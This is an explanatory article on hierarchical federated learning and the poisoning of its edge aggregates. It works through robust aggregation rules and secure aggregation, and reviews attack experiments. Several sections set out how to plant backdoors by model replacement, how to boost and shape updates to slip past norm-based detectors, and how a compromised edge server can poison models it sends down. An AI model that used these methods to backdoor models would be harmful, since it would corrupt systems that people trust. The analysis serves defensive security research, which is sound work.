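# Hierarchical federated learning and poisoned edge aggregates

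## How does federated learning through edge servers work?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices, such as phones, cars or hospital computers. Each device, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back the trained copy, or just the change in it. A server then merges the copies. Hierarchical federated learning merges them in stages. An edge server, usually a machine at a mobile base station or a local gateway, merges the models of nearby clients into a single model called an edge aggregate. A cloud server then merges the edge aggregates into one global model.

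### Federated averaging with one server

Hierarchical federated learning extends a basic algorithm called federated averaging, which uses one server and no edge servers. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging.

Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, which for this purpose is just a long list of numbers, the parameters. Each chosen client runs some steps of gradient descent: it nudges the parameters again and again in whichever direction lowers the model's error on its own data. The client sends the result back, and the server takes a weighted average:

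w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the model from client k, nₖ is the number of training examples on that client, and n is the total over all clients in the average. A client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it fitted the full training set better than either network did. Federated averaging resembles the second case because every round starts from one shared model.

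Federated averaging reduces communication by having each phone do a lot of training between uploads. This suits phones because they compute quickly but upload slowly (McMahan and colleagues assumed 1 MB per second or less). In their experiments, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a baseline that synchronised after every gradient step.

Long stretches of local training cause problems when the clients' data differ, because each client's model drifts toward whatever suits its own data. Data are independent and identically distributed, or IID, when every client's examples look like random draws from one common pool. Data on phones are non-IID. One person photographs dogs, another photographs receipts, and neither collection represents the population. Non-IID data also make poisoning harder to spot, since an honest client with odd data can send a model that looks much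 like an attacker's.

### Why put servers at the edge?

A cloud server can reach millions of clients, but over slow and unpredictable links. A server at a base station has fast links but covers only the clients within range, so it learns from less data and produces a less accurate model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning*, proposed using both. Edge servers frequently average their clients' models over the fast links, and the cloud server occasionally averages the edge servers' models over the slow ones. This also reduces traffic to the cloud, because the cloud server receives one model per edge server instead of one per client.

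The number of clients is another reason to use a hierarchy. NVIDIA's *Edge Computing*, a page about its federated learning software FLARE, considers tens of thousands of devices connected at once from a pool of millions. One server can't handle that many clients directly, so FLARE puts a tree of aggregators in between. *Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Vuknić, 2025) adds that a lone aggregator is a single point of failure. A hierarchy solves this problem less fully than the load problem, since one cloud server still sits at the top.

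### HierFAVG step by step

Liu and colleagues called their algorithm HierFAVG, for hierarchical federated averaging. Its two averaging intervals are κ₁, the number of local training steps between edge averages, and κ₂, the number of edge averages between cloud averages.

1. The cloud server sends the global model to every edge server, and each edge server passes it to its clients.
2. Each client runs κ₁ steps of gradient descent on its own data and uploads its model to its edge server.
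3. Each edge server e averages the models of its clients, with weights for the amount of data: wₑ = (Σ nᵢwᵢ) / Nₑ. The sum runs over the clients of that edge server, and Nₑ is the number of examples they hold together. This completes one edge round.
4. The edge server sends the average back to its own clients, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until there have been κ₂ edge rounds.
5. The cloud server averages the edge aggregates, again by amount of data: w = (Σ Nₑwₑ) / N, where N is the number of examples in the whole system. This completes one cloud round, and the new global model goes back down to every client.

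A client therefore takes κ₁ × κ₂ training steps between one global model and the next. When κ₂ = 1, the algorithm reduces to ordinary federated averaging.

For example, suppose the model is a single number that starts at 0, and each client has a value that best fits its own data. Each training step moves the model half of the remaining distance to that value. With κ₁ = κ₂ = 2, a client covers three quarters of the distance in each edge round.

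| Client | Edge server | Examples | Best value for its data | Model sent in edge round 1 | Model sent in edge round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 300 | 20 | 15 | 18 |
| C | 2 | 100 | 28 | 21 | 27 |
| D | 2 | 100 | 36 | 27 | 33 |

In the first edge round, edge server 1 computes (100 × 3 + 300 × 15) / 400 = 12, and edge server 2 computes (21 + 27) / 2 = 24. Clients A and B start the next round from 12, while C and D start from 24. After the second edge round, the two averages are 15 and 30. Edge server 1's clients hold 400 examples and edge server 2's hold 200, so the cloud server computes (400 × 15 + 200 × 30) / 600 = 20. All four clients then receive 20.

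Client A has a quarter of the weight at its edge server, which has two thirds of the weight in the cloud, so A's share of the global model is one sixth, the same as its share of the data. The cloud server received only the edge servers' aggregates, 15 and 30. The aggregate of 15 would have been the same if A and B had both sent 15 instead of 6 and 18.

(In this toy problem one server that averaged after four uninterrupted local steps would also arrive at 20. The edge rounds change the result only when clients' losses have different shapes, as they do in real networks.)

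### What the first experiments saved

The 2019 experiments were simulations with 50 clients, five edge servers and one cloud server. Liu and colleagues gave every client the same processor and radio and assumed that a message to the cloud takes ten times as long as a message to the edge. In the main test, they trained a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and each client held images of only one digit. In one arrangement, the ten clients of each edge server covered all ten digits, so the data was similar across edge servers. In the other, they covered only five digits, so the data differed between edge servers. The table gives the training time and the energy each device used before the model reached 85% accuracy.

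| κ₁ | κ₂ | Time, similar edges | Energy, similar edges | Time, differing edges | Energy, differing edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 385.9 s | 29.4 J | 405.5 s | 30.8 J |
| 30 | 2 | 251.1 s | 21.9 J | 312.4 s | 28.6 J |
| 15 | 4 | 177.3 s | 10.1 J | 218.5 s | 26.9 J |
| 6 | 10 | 97.7 s | 19.0 J | 148.4 s | 28.9 J |

Time falls with each row of the table. Energy falls and then rises, because more frequent edge averaging saves computation but requires more radio transmissions. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs that needs a far bigger network, the time to 70% accuracy dropped from 109,800 to 49,350 seconds. Device energy dipped slightly at κ₂ = 2, then rose to almost double the starting figure. More frequent edge averaging therefore seems to save time reliably under the assumed delays, but it saves energy only if the intervals are chosen carefully.

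Liu and colleagues explain the gap between the two arrangements with a bound on how far hierarchical training can stray from training on all the data in one place. The bound grows only quadratically with κ₂ when data differ between the clients of one edge server, but exponentially when data differ between edge servers. Their experiments were consistent with this. With κ₁ fixed at 60, raising κ₂ did almost no harm when the edge servers had similar data, but slowed training when they didn't.

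In a later design by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*Hierarchical Federated Learning with Quantization*, 2021), clients and edge servers send compressed updates, which are changes to the model, instead of the model itself. Without compression, a model and an update carry the same information as long as the receiver knows the starting point, and research on poisoning uses the two interchangeably.

### How researchers describe the architecture now

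The training loop has hardly changed since 2019. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Hierarchical Federated Learning over 5G/NextG Wireless Networking*, give the same steps under different letters, and single out as the main weakness that edge models evolve in isolation between cloud rounds and drift apart. (Their remedy lets some clients attach to several edge servers.)

The account of what the middle layer is for has changed. In *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Networked AI*, Azimi-Abarghouyi, Bennis and Tassiulas (2026) argue that saving traffic is too narrow a justification. An edge layer can also absorb differences between clients' data, run a different optimisation method from the layers above and below, or host privacy protection. They see no reason to stop at one middle layer, and sketch a six-layer network that includes drones and satellites. However, they list the propagation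 of errors through several stages as one of the bottlenecks of deep hierarchies.

The client-edge-cloud arrangement has more than one name. Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues call it "two-tier", apparently because it has two stages of aggregation. *Fed-BAC* (2026), which groups edge servers into clusters with their own models, calls it "three-tier" because it counts the clients as a tier.

### Poisoning and Byzantine behaviour

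Poisoning means corrupting training data or model updates so that the trained model fails or misbehaves. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) sorts the attacks by what the attacker controls and what they want.

In data poisoning, the attacker alters some of the training examples, for instance by changing their labels, and the client's software trains on them as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client itself and can send any update. Model poisoning is stronger because the attacker can send any update that data poisoning could produce, as well as many that it couldn't.

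An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse in general, while a backdoor makes it misbehave only on chosen inputs and leaves ordinary accuracy intact. Sun and colleagues give the examples of an image classifier that labels certain green cars as birds but gets other cars right, and a text model that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". Backdoors are harder to detect because the model still passes normal tests and the defender doesn't know which inputs to try.

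Federated learning took the idea of Byzantine behaviour from distributed computing. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines a Byzantine machine as one that may send any message, may know the data and the algorithm in full, and may collude with others. The term covers crashes and faulty hardware as well as malice. A defence that works against Byzantine clients doesn't depend on the attacker's motives, but it does require a limit on how many clients are Byzantine. Servers can be Byzantine too, and a compromised edge server can replace its whole aggregate.

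### Robust replacements for the average

A single Byzantine client that knows the other clients' updates can move a plain average to any value it chooses. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every weighted average with non-zero weights. Suppose four honest clients send the updates 1, 3, 4 and 4, whose mean is 3. A fifth client can move the mean to 20 by sending 5 × 20 − 12 = 88. An attacker who can't see the honest updates has to guess their sum, but near convergence, when those updates are small, a rough guess is enough.

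The median of the same five numbers is 4, and it stays 4 even if the attacker sends a million. If the attacker sends −88, the median becomes 3. The attacker can still move the result, but only within the range of the honest values. Robust aggregation rules generally limit the damage from a minority of bad inputs but don't eliminate it.

A real update has thousands or millions of numbers. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the values at each position. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values at each position and averages the rest. In the example, cutting one value from each end removes the attacker's 88 but also the honest 1, and the mean of the rest is (3 + 4 + 4) / 3, or about 3.67.

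Yin and colleagues worked out how accurate such rules can be. Suppose m machines hold n examples each and a fraction α of the machines is Byzantine. For strongly convex problems, no method can push the error below the order of α/√n + 1/√(nm). The second term is the usual statistical error. The first is the unavoidable error caused by the Byzantine machines, and it doesn't shrink as more machines join. The trimmed mean reaches this limit up to minor factors, and the median does so when each machine has enough data. The proof assumes that every machine draws its data from the same distribution, but federated clients don't.

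Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, compares whole updates instead of single coordinates. A tempting rule would be to choose the update closest to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluders can beat it: one sends something enormous to drag the centre of the group away, and the other sits on the new centre. Krum therefore looks only at near neighbours. Given n updates of which up to f may be Byzantine, it works as follows:

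1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. The sum is the update's score.
3. Return the update with the lowest score.

With n = 5 and f = 1, each update in the example has two neighbours. The value 1 scores 13, the value 3 scores 2, each 4 scores 1 and the value 88 scores 14,112. Krum returns 4, which has the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so it discards fewer honest updates. Here the four lowest-scoring updates average 3, which is also the honest mean.

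Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They measure a rule by the worst-case squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the spread of the honest updates. If f of n updates are Byzantine, this worst-case ratio is at least f / (n − 2f) for any rule. The permitted error grows with the honest spread, so non-IID data weaken the guarantee. Small groups are also vulnerable. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires n to exceed 2f + 2, so it does not cover a cloud server with only four edge servers if even one is Byzantine. A variant in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) counts one more neighbour and tolerates any f below n/2.

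All these rules are weaker when clients' data vary a lot. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) point out in *ByzFL* that honest updates may then lie so far apart that a robust rule discards some as outliers, like the 1 in the example. Their software library includes methods that first pull the updates closer together, for instance by mixing each one with its nearest neighbours.

Norm clipping instead keeps every update but limits its norm, or overall length. The server sets a limit M and shrinks any longer update to that length, so an update Δ becomes Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M). With M = 6, the attacker's 88 shrinks to 6 and the mean in the example becomes 3.6.

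Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. Most honest updates had a norm below 2, and clipping updates to a norm of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, even with an attacker in every round. A limit of 5 wasn't enough alone but helped when combined with a little random noise. These results depended partly on the attacks known at the time. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) presents a backdoor attack that simulates other clients' later updates and picks changes that those updates are unlikely to overwrite. It gets past a tight norm limit, although Krum, Multi-Krum and the median stop it. Clipping is still worthwhile against very large updates, but it needs to be combined with other defenses.

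### Secure aggregation

Model updates can leak private data. For example, the parameters that change in a typing model can reveal which words a person typed. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets a server learn only the sum of its clients' updates.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that hides each client's value with random masks that cancel when the server adds the messages. Suppose two clients hold 6 and 18 and agree on a secret random number, say 50. One adds it and sends 56, and the other subtracts it and sends −32. The server can't work out either client's number from these messages, but they add up to 24, the true sum. With more clients, every pair agrees on such a mask, and the arithmetic wraps around like a clock so that each masked value looks completely random.

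When a client drops out, the masks it shared with its partners no longer cancel. Clients therefore give one another fragments of their secrets beforehand, so that enough remaining clients can rebuild a missing mask. A second mask on each update stops the server from using this recovery step to unmask a client that was only late. The protocol tolerates up to a third of the clients dropping out. With about a thousand clients and a million parameters, it uses 1.73 times the traffic of unprotected uploads.

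Bonawitz and colleagues assumed that all clients follow the protocol honestly. The masks hide poisoned updates as well as honest ones, and an edge server that can read only the sum of its clients' updates can't take their median or compute Krum scores. Clipping is a partial exception because, as Sun and colleagues suggest, clients could attach a cryptographic proof that their hidden update respects the norm limit. In 2019, doing this efficiently was still an open research problem.

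## How does a poisoned update reach the global model?

A poisoned update can enter a hierarchy through a client or an edge server. A malicious client sends it to an honest edge server, which averages it with the other clients' updates and forwards the resulting edge aggregate to the cloud server. An attacker who controls the edge server can ignore the clients' updates and send a made-up aggregate. In both cases, the cloud server then averages the poisoned aggregate into the global model.

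### What can each attacker do?

Most research on poisoning considers only malicious clients. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) treats poisoned local updates as the only means of attack. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a defence for a single server, which it assumes is honest. Some research on hierarchical federated learning also assumes that the edge servers are honest. *SHFL* (Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2024) assumes that all attackers are clients and relies on the edge servers to filter them out.

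Trusting an edge server is riskier than trusting a cloud data centre. *Fed-MS* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that many edge servers stand outdoors and are easier to attack. *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) gives another reason: different organisations may run the edge servers, with no basis for trusting one another. It adds that a crash or a bad software release can produce the same wrong report as an attack, so protection against compromised edge servers is useful even where nobody expects an attack.

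*Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (Alqattan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) considers both malicious clients and compromised edge servers, but assumes the cloud server is secure. An attacker who controlled the cloud server could write the global model directly, so no defence at the edge would help.

Malicious clients can coordinate what they send, but they can't stop an honest edge server from running a defence, such as taking a median instead of a mean.

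A compromised edge server controls everything that passes between its clients and the cloud. It can:

- replace its aggregate with any model, or scale up the change in it;
- drop honest clients, so that the aggregate reflects only the clients that suit the attacker;
- invent clients and include made-up updates from them;
- overstate the amount of data behind its aggregate, which raises its weight in the cloud average;
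- send its own clients a poisoned model between cloud rounds.

It can also skip any defence that it was supposed to run on its clients' updates.

An attacker who can already write the whole aggregate gains little by inventing or dropping clients. These tactics matter more when the cloud server requires evidence about individual clients, or when cryptography prevents the edge server from forging their messages. *DIST-FL* (2026) studies servers that aggregate inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents the server's operator can't read or alter. An attacker can't forge messages between clients and the enclave, but can still block or replay them, or restart the enclave from an old saved state. *PRoVeFL* (2026) also considers servers that drop selected updates or return a wrong global model to the clients.

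### How far can one participant move the global model?

Edge server e has weight pₑ = Nₑ / N in the cloud average. If it sends wₑ + δ instead of wₑ, nothing else in the average changes, so the global model shifts from w to w + pₑδ.

A client's deviation passes through two averages. If client i deviates by d, its edge aggregate shifts by (nᵢ / Nₑ)d. The global model then shifts by

(Nₑ / N) × (nᵢ / Nₑ) × d = (nᵢ / N)d

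In the earlier example of clients A to D, the global model came to 20. Suppose A sends 66 instead of 6 in the last edge round, a deviation of 60. A has a quarter of the weight at its edge server, so the edge aggregate rises by 15, from 15 to 30. The edge server has two thirds of the weight in the cloud, so the global model rises by 10, from 20 to 30. This is one sixth of A's deviation, which matches A's one-sixth share of all the data.

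The global model would shift by the same amount if a single server averaged all four clients, so two stages of plain averaging dilute a poisoned update exactly as much as one. If a hierarchy with plain averaging resists poisoning better in an experiment, the reason is probably something else, such as the extra rounds of honest training between cloud rounds.

If 100 clients hold equal amounts of data and each of ten edge servers handles ten clients, one client has a weight of 1% and one edge server has a weight of 10%. To replace the global model with one of their choice, attackers have to multiply their deviation by the inverse of their weight. This factor, called the boost, is about 100 for a client and about 10 for an edge server. Ten colluding clients have the same combined weight as one edge server, so each also needs a boost of about 10.

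These weights depend on data counts that the cloud server usually can't check. If one of the ten edge servers claims ten times its real amount, its weight rises from 10% to 10/19, or about 53%. A client can also lie about its count. If one client in 100 claims 100 times its real amount, its weight in the global model becomes 100/199, or about half, because its honest edge server passes the inflated total on to the cloud. A defence that reweights edge servers can have the same problem. Tavallaie and colleagues give an edge model more weight if it is close to the global model and if more data went into it, so overstating the count would still increase its weight.

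Ordinary averaging puts no limit on the deviation δ, but Joo and colleagues study a system that does. Each client sends only the sign of its gradient for each parameter, +1 or −1. Each edge server reports the majority sign among its clients, and the cloud server takes a vote among the edge servers, weighted by size. At worst, a compromised edge server reports −1 where the true majority is +1. This deviation of 2 changes the vote total by at most twice the server's weight, so it changes the outcome only when the honest vote is close. The protocol doesn't detect a false vote that is correctly formatted.

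### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced the boosted attack under the name model replacement. They studied federated learning with one server, which updates the global model G as follows:

G′ = G + (η / n) Σ (Lᵢ − G)

Here n is the total number of clients, Lᵢ is the model from client i, and the sum runs over the clients chosen for the round. The global learning rate η controls how strongly one round changes the model. An attacker who controls one chosen client wants G′ to equal a backdoored model X. Near convergence the honest clients' changes roughly cancel, so the attacker can solve for the model to send:

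L = G + (n / η)(X − G)

The server multiplies this client's change by η / n, which cancels the boost of n / η and leaves X.

In their image experiment, 100 clients took part, the server chose ten per round and η was 1, so the boost was 100. A plain average of the ten chosen clients corresponds to η = 10 and needs a boost of only 10. The required boost therefore depends on the client's weight in the round when it attacks. In a hierarchy where only a tenth of the clients take part in each round, a chosen client could have the same 10% weight as a whole edge server, though it would get fewer chances to attack.

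The same calculation explains why an ordinary poisoned update often fails. Without a boost, a client with a weight of 1% moves the global model only 1% of the way to X, and honest clients can soon undo that. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this unboosted attack as their baseline, and it failed to plant a backdoor when one malicious client attacked in a single round. Model replacement immediately brought accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without hurting accuracy on the main task. When the attacker could attack repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of the clients in the image task worked about as well as the baseline with 20%.

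An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the boost from round to round and check whether the backdoor appears in the next global model. Even a boost too small to replace the model can plant a usable backdoor. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes how to make the attack more precise by having a client subtract its own contribution from the global model to estimate the sum of everyone else's updates in the previous round. In a hierarchy, a client could also do this with each new edge model to estimate what its neighbours sent. A compromised edge server that can read its clients' updates only has to estimate the other edge servers' contributions.

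A boosted update is easy to spot if the server can inspect it, because it is far longer than an honest client's update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed two ways to avoid detection. One adds a penalty to the attacker's training for whatever the server's detector would flag as unusual. The other trains the backdoored model normally and then boosts the update only up to the maximum length the server allows. If that maximum is S, a client with a weight of 1% can move the global model by at most 0.01 × S per round.

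Large boosts helped less in the later *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), where multiplying the malicious models' weights by 5 or 10 made a backdoor only slightly more successful and lowered the global model's accuracy. A boost seems to matter most to an attacker with few clients and few chances to attack. Defence papers still test boosts, and *OptiGradTrust* (2025) includes a tenfold one among its five attacks. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* also tests a small change along a direction where honest updates already vary, which is much harder to detect.

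### How many edge aggregates can a few clients contaminate?

How malicious clients are spread across the edge servers matters a great deal if the cloud server uses a robust aggregation rule, since such rules need most of their inputs to be good. Under plain averaging, it has no effect, because the malicious clients' total weight is the same however they are spread.

Suppose again that there are ten edge servers with ten clients each, and that five malicious clients land in random places. Consider one edge server. The first malicious client lands somewhere else with probability 90/100, the second with probability 89/99, and so on. The chance that all five miss this edge server is

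(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 0.584

Each edge server therefore has a 41.6% chance of having at least one malicious client, and on average about 4.2 of the ten edge aggregates are contaminated. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Contaminated edge aggregates out of 10, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 4.2 |
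| 7 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 9.0 |

When 10% of the clients are malicious, most of the aggregates in a typical cloud round are contaminated. Because the clients are grouped, a robust rule that would easily handle ten bad updates among 100 instead receives six or seven bad inputs among ten.

Contamination isn't always serious. If one client in ten sends an unboosted update, it makes up only a tenth of its edge aggregate, and the aggregate may still be close to the honest one. However, a client that boosts its update can move a plain average anywhere, so a worst-case guarantee has to treat every contaminated aggregate as lost. Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*, make this assumption about groups of clients whose updates a server averages before applying a robust rule. They conclude that the number of malicious clients the system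 can tolerate falls in proportion to the group size. (They also regroup the clients at random, which geography makes difficult when each group belongs to a base station.)

The experiments suggest that this drawback isn't only theoretical. When 12 of 60 clients trained on wrong labels, the trimmed mean and Krum both worked with groups of three, but accuracy fell as the groups grew.

### How many attackers does it take to break a median?

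A robust rule breaks when attackers can push its output as far as they like. Suppose there are nine edge servers with 11 clients each, and the attacker can choose which servers the malicious clients connect to. The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients, or of compromised edge servers, that breaks each design.

| At the edge | At the cloud | Malicious clients needed | Compromised edge servers needed |
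|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Median | Mean | 6 | 1 |
| Mean | Median | 5 | 5 |
| Median | Median | 30 | 5 |
| No edge aggregation | One median over all 99 clients | 50 | Not applicable |

When 99 clients are split into nine groups of 11, with a mean at the edge and a median at the cloud, five malicious clients in different groups are enough to corrupt the global model. Each can ruin its own group's edge aggregate, and five ruined aggregates are a majority of nine. Velicheti and colleagues' rule gives the same result: a median over 99 clients tolerates 49 malicious ones, and 49 divided by the group size of 11 is about 4.5, so the design tolerates four malicious clients but not five.

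With medians at both stages, an attacker needs six of the 11 clients at an edge server to control its median, and five such edge servers to control the cloud median, for a total of 5 × 6 = 30 clients. This is much better than five, but well short of the 50 needed to control a single median over all clients. The 30 clients are under a third of the total, but they are enough because they form a majority at most of the edge servers.

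Statisticians met this problem long before federated learning. The remedian, which Rousseeuw and Bassett analysed in 1990, estimates the median of a long stream of numbers by taking medians of small batches, then medians of those medians, and so on, which saves memory. Labo (2024), in *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians*, gives its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can ruin the result. With k stages and b inputs to each median, it is

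(⌈b/2⌉ / b)ᵏ

The brackets mean rounding up. For two stages with 11 inputs each, the result is (6/11)², or about 30%. With 101 inputs each, it is about 25.5%, and it approaches one quarter as the groups grow. Each further stage halves this limit. Alqattan and colleagues test one hierarchy with a second layer of edge servers, which gives it three stages of aggregation. If all three stages used medians, the limit for large groups would be one eighth of the clients.

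These figures describe the worst placement. If 30 malicious clients landed at random among the 99, each edge server would have about three of them on average, and it would be very unlikely for five servers to have six or more. But attackers may be able to choose the placement, since someone who wants to control a base station's median can take devices there. Unequal groups make this easier if the cloud median counts every edge server once, because two malicious clients can control an edge server that has only three clients. A malicious client in an overlapping coverage area can also contaminate two aggregates if it reports to both edge servers.

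*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) analyses a single-server version of averaging at the edge. The server divides the clients' gradients into batches, averages each batch, and takes the geometric median of the averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. Averaging first reduces the noise in each input to the median, which helps when every client has little data. More than half of the batches must be free of bad gradients, so the server needs more than twice as many batches as there are malicious clients. A single server can create as many batches as it needs, but in a hierarchical system the network fixes the number of edge servers, and secure aggregation may prevent those servers from computing anything but a sum.

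Better aggregation at the edge doesn't protect against compromised edge servers. Five of the nine can break the cloud median even if all 99 clients are honest. Mixed attacks need fewer malicious clients than the table lists. With medians at both stages, an attacker who controls two edge servers needs 18 malicious clients at three others instead of 30 at five. Removing the edge medians and forwarding every client's update to the cloud wouldn't necessarily help, because if the edge servers can forge what they forward, five of them control 55 of the 99 updates, enough to break the single median too.

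### How does poison spread back down?

Between cloud rounds, a poisoned update reaches only the clients of its own edge server. Each cloud round then sends any backdoor in the global model to honest clients at every edge server.

Within the group, a malicious client gets κ₂ chances to attack per cloud round, one in each edge round. The combined effect of these attacks depends on how quickly honest training removes the damage. In the example with clients A to D, each edge round removes three quarters of any earlier shift in the edge model. If A deviates by 60 in the first edge round instead of the last, the edge model still rises by 15, but only 3.75 of this is left when the aggregate goes to the cloud. The global model then rises by 2.5 instead of 10, so an attacker who can poison only one edge round does the most damage in the last one.

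Backdoors can last longer because honest clients may have no data that corrects them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found this in a next-word prediction model. Most of its parameters belonged to individual words, and a client changed only those for words in its own data, so a backdoor attached to a rare phrase was rarely overwritten. If honest training doesn't correct the poisoned changes, repeated attacks add up in full. For example, a client with a tenth of the weight at its edge server can move the edge model by a modest amount d in total if it deviates by d in each of ten edge rounds, without boosting its updates.

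A compromised edge server can use the downward path more directly, by altering the model it sends to its clients. Suppose edge server 1 should send A and B the value 12 after the first edge round, but sends 52. Both clients then train honestly. A uploads 16 instead of 6, and B uploads 28 instead of 18. The edge server averages these correctly and reports 25 instead of 15, which moves the global model from 20 to about 26.7. A check on the edge server's final averaging would find nothing wrong, because the poison is already in the honest clients' updates. Catching this attack also requires checking the model that the edge server sent down.

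Clients are poorly equipped to detect a poisoned model. Qi and colleagues, who study clients that receive models from several servers, note that a compromised server can send a different model to each client, and that clients can't detect this if they can't communicate with one another. In the basic hierarchy of Liu and colleagues, each client receives models from only one edge server, so it has no other server's model for comparison.

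The global model also passes through the edge server on its way to the clients. A digital signature from the cloud server would reveal any change to it, and a signed round number would stop the edge server from passing off an old global model as the current one. Neither measure protects the edge models sent between cloud rounds, because the edge server produces them. Even if the cloud server protects the rest of the system by rejecting every aggregate from a compromised edge server, the clients behind that edge server can keep receiving poisoned models.

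## What have attack experiments on hierarchical systems found?

Few researchers have attacked a hierarchical system and measured the damage. In the broadest test, Alqattan and colleagues at Newcastle University compared federated learning through a single server with hierarchies that had one or two layers of edge servers. Attacks meant to lower accuracy did little harm to the hierarchies, but backdoors succeeded more often in them than in the single-server system. Both results are hard to interpret because the systems also trained for different lengths of time.

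### The Newcastle set-up

Each system had 100 clients, which trained image classifiers on non-IID shares of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). In the three-level tree, 20 edge servers each handled five clients and connected directly to the cloud server. The four-level tree added four middle servers below the cloud, each connected to five edge servers. Every server used plain federated averaging.

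The researchers tried four attacks, with 1, 5 or 10 malicious clients or compromised edge servers:

- **Random label flipping:** malicious clients train on wrong labels chosen at random.
- **Targeted label flipping:** malicious clients relabel chosen inputs to plant a backdoor.
- **Client sign flipping:** malicious clients reverse the sign of every parameter in the models they send.
- **Edge sign flipping:** compromised edge servers do the same to their aggregates.

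The cloud server and the middle servers stayed honest. For each attack, the researchers measured the error rate on ordinary test images. For backdoors, they also measured how often the model gave a backdoored input the label the attacker wanted.

All the systems ran for 20 cloud rounds, but the trees also ran extra rounds between cloud rounds. The table shows the total training in epochs, where one epoch is one pass through a client's data.

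| System | Rounds of client training | Epochs per client, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Epochs per client, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Three-level tree | 40 | 40 | 240 |
| Four-level tree | 120 | 120 | 720 |

Clients in the four-level tree therefore trained six times as long as clients with one server. Without any attack, the four-level tree was the most accurate of the three federated systems and the single server the least. The extra training alone could explain this ranking. Alqattan's doctoral thesis *Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems* (2025), which repeats the study, lists the additional rounds as one of several reasons.

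### How much did untargeted attacks hurt?

Random label flipping by ten of 100 clients raised the error on MNIST by only 0.2 percentage points. The trees were slightly more affected than the single server, so this small effect isn't evidence that a hierarchy helps. *XFED* (2026) notes that earlier research on ordinary federated learning also found that data poisoning lowers accuracy only weakly.

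Alqattan and colleagues suggest that a server picks only a few clients per round and so rarely picks a malicious one. But they also assume the selected clients stay the same throughout training, so a malicious client would take part in every round or in none. A simpler explanation is that 90% of the clients still had correct labels, and random mistakes don't push the model in any consistent direction.

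The best evidence for the trees came from client sign flipping, where ten malicious clients did significant damage to the single-server system but little to either tree. The thesis plots these errors on scales that run to 16% for MNIST and to 90% for CIFAR-10, which is the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

Alqattan and colleagues think the hierarchical systems did better because the extra stages of averaging dilute each client's influence. However, two stages of plain averaging give a client the same weight as one stage. The hierarchical systems may have done better because they trained for longer. It may also have helped that an edge server with no malicious clients trains undisturbed until the next cloud round. An experiment that gave every system the same number of epochs could distinguish between these explanations.

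Edge sign flipping had a small effect too. In the three-level tree, the error rose by at most 0.4 points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose by 3 to 4 points in both trees. The four-level tree had lower error than the three-level tree on all three datasets, but it had also trained three times as long.

(Even 0.4 points isn't trivial on an easy dataset. The MNIST error rates in this test were roughly 0.8% to 1.6%, and a model that goes from 1% to 1.4% makes 40% more mistakes.)

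### Why did flipped edge models do so little harm?

Simple arithmetic explains much of this result without any special resilience in the hierarchy. Suppose all the edge servers hold equal amounts of data and have nearly the same model w, which is plausible because they all start each cloud round from the same global model. If a fraction f of them send −w instead, the average is

(1 − f)w + f(−w) = (1 − 2f)w

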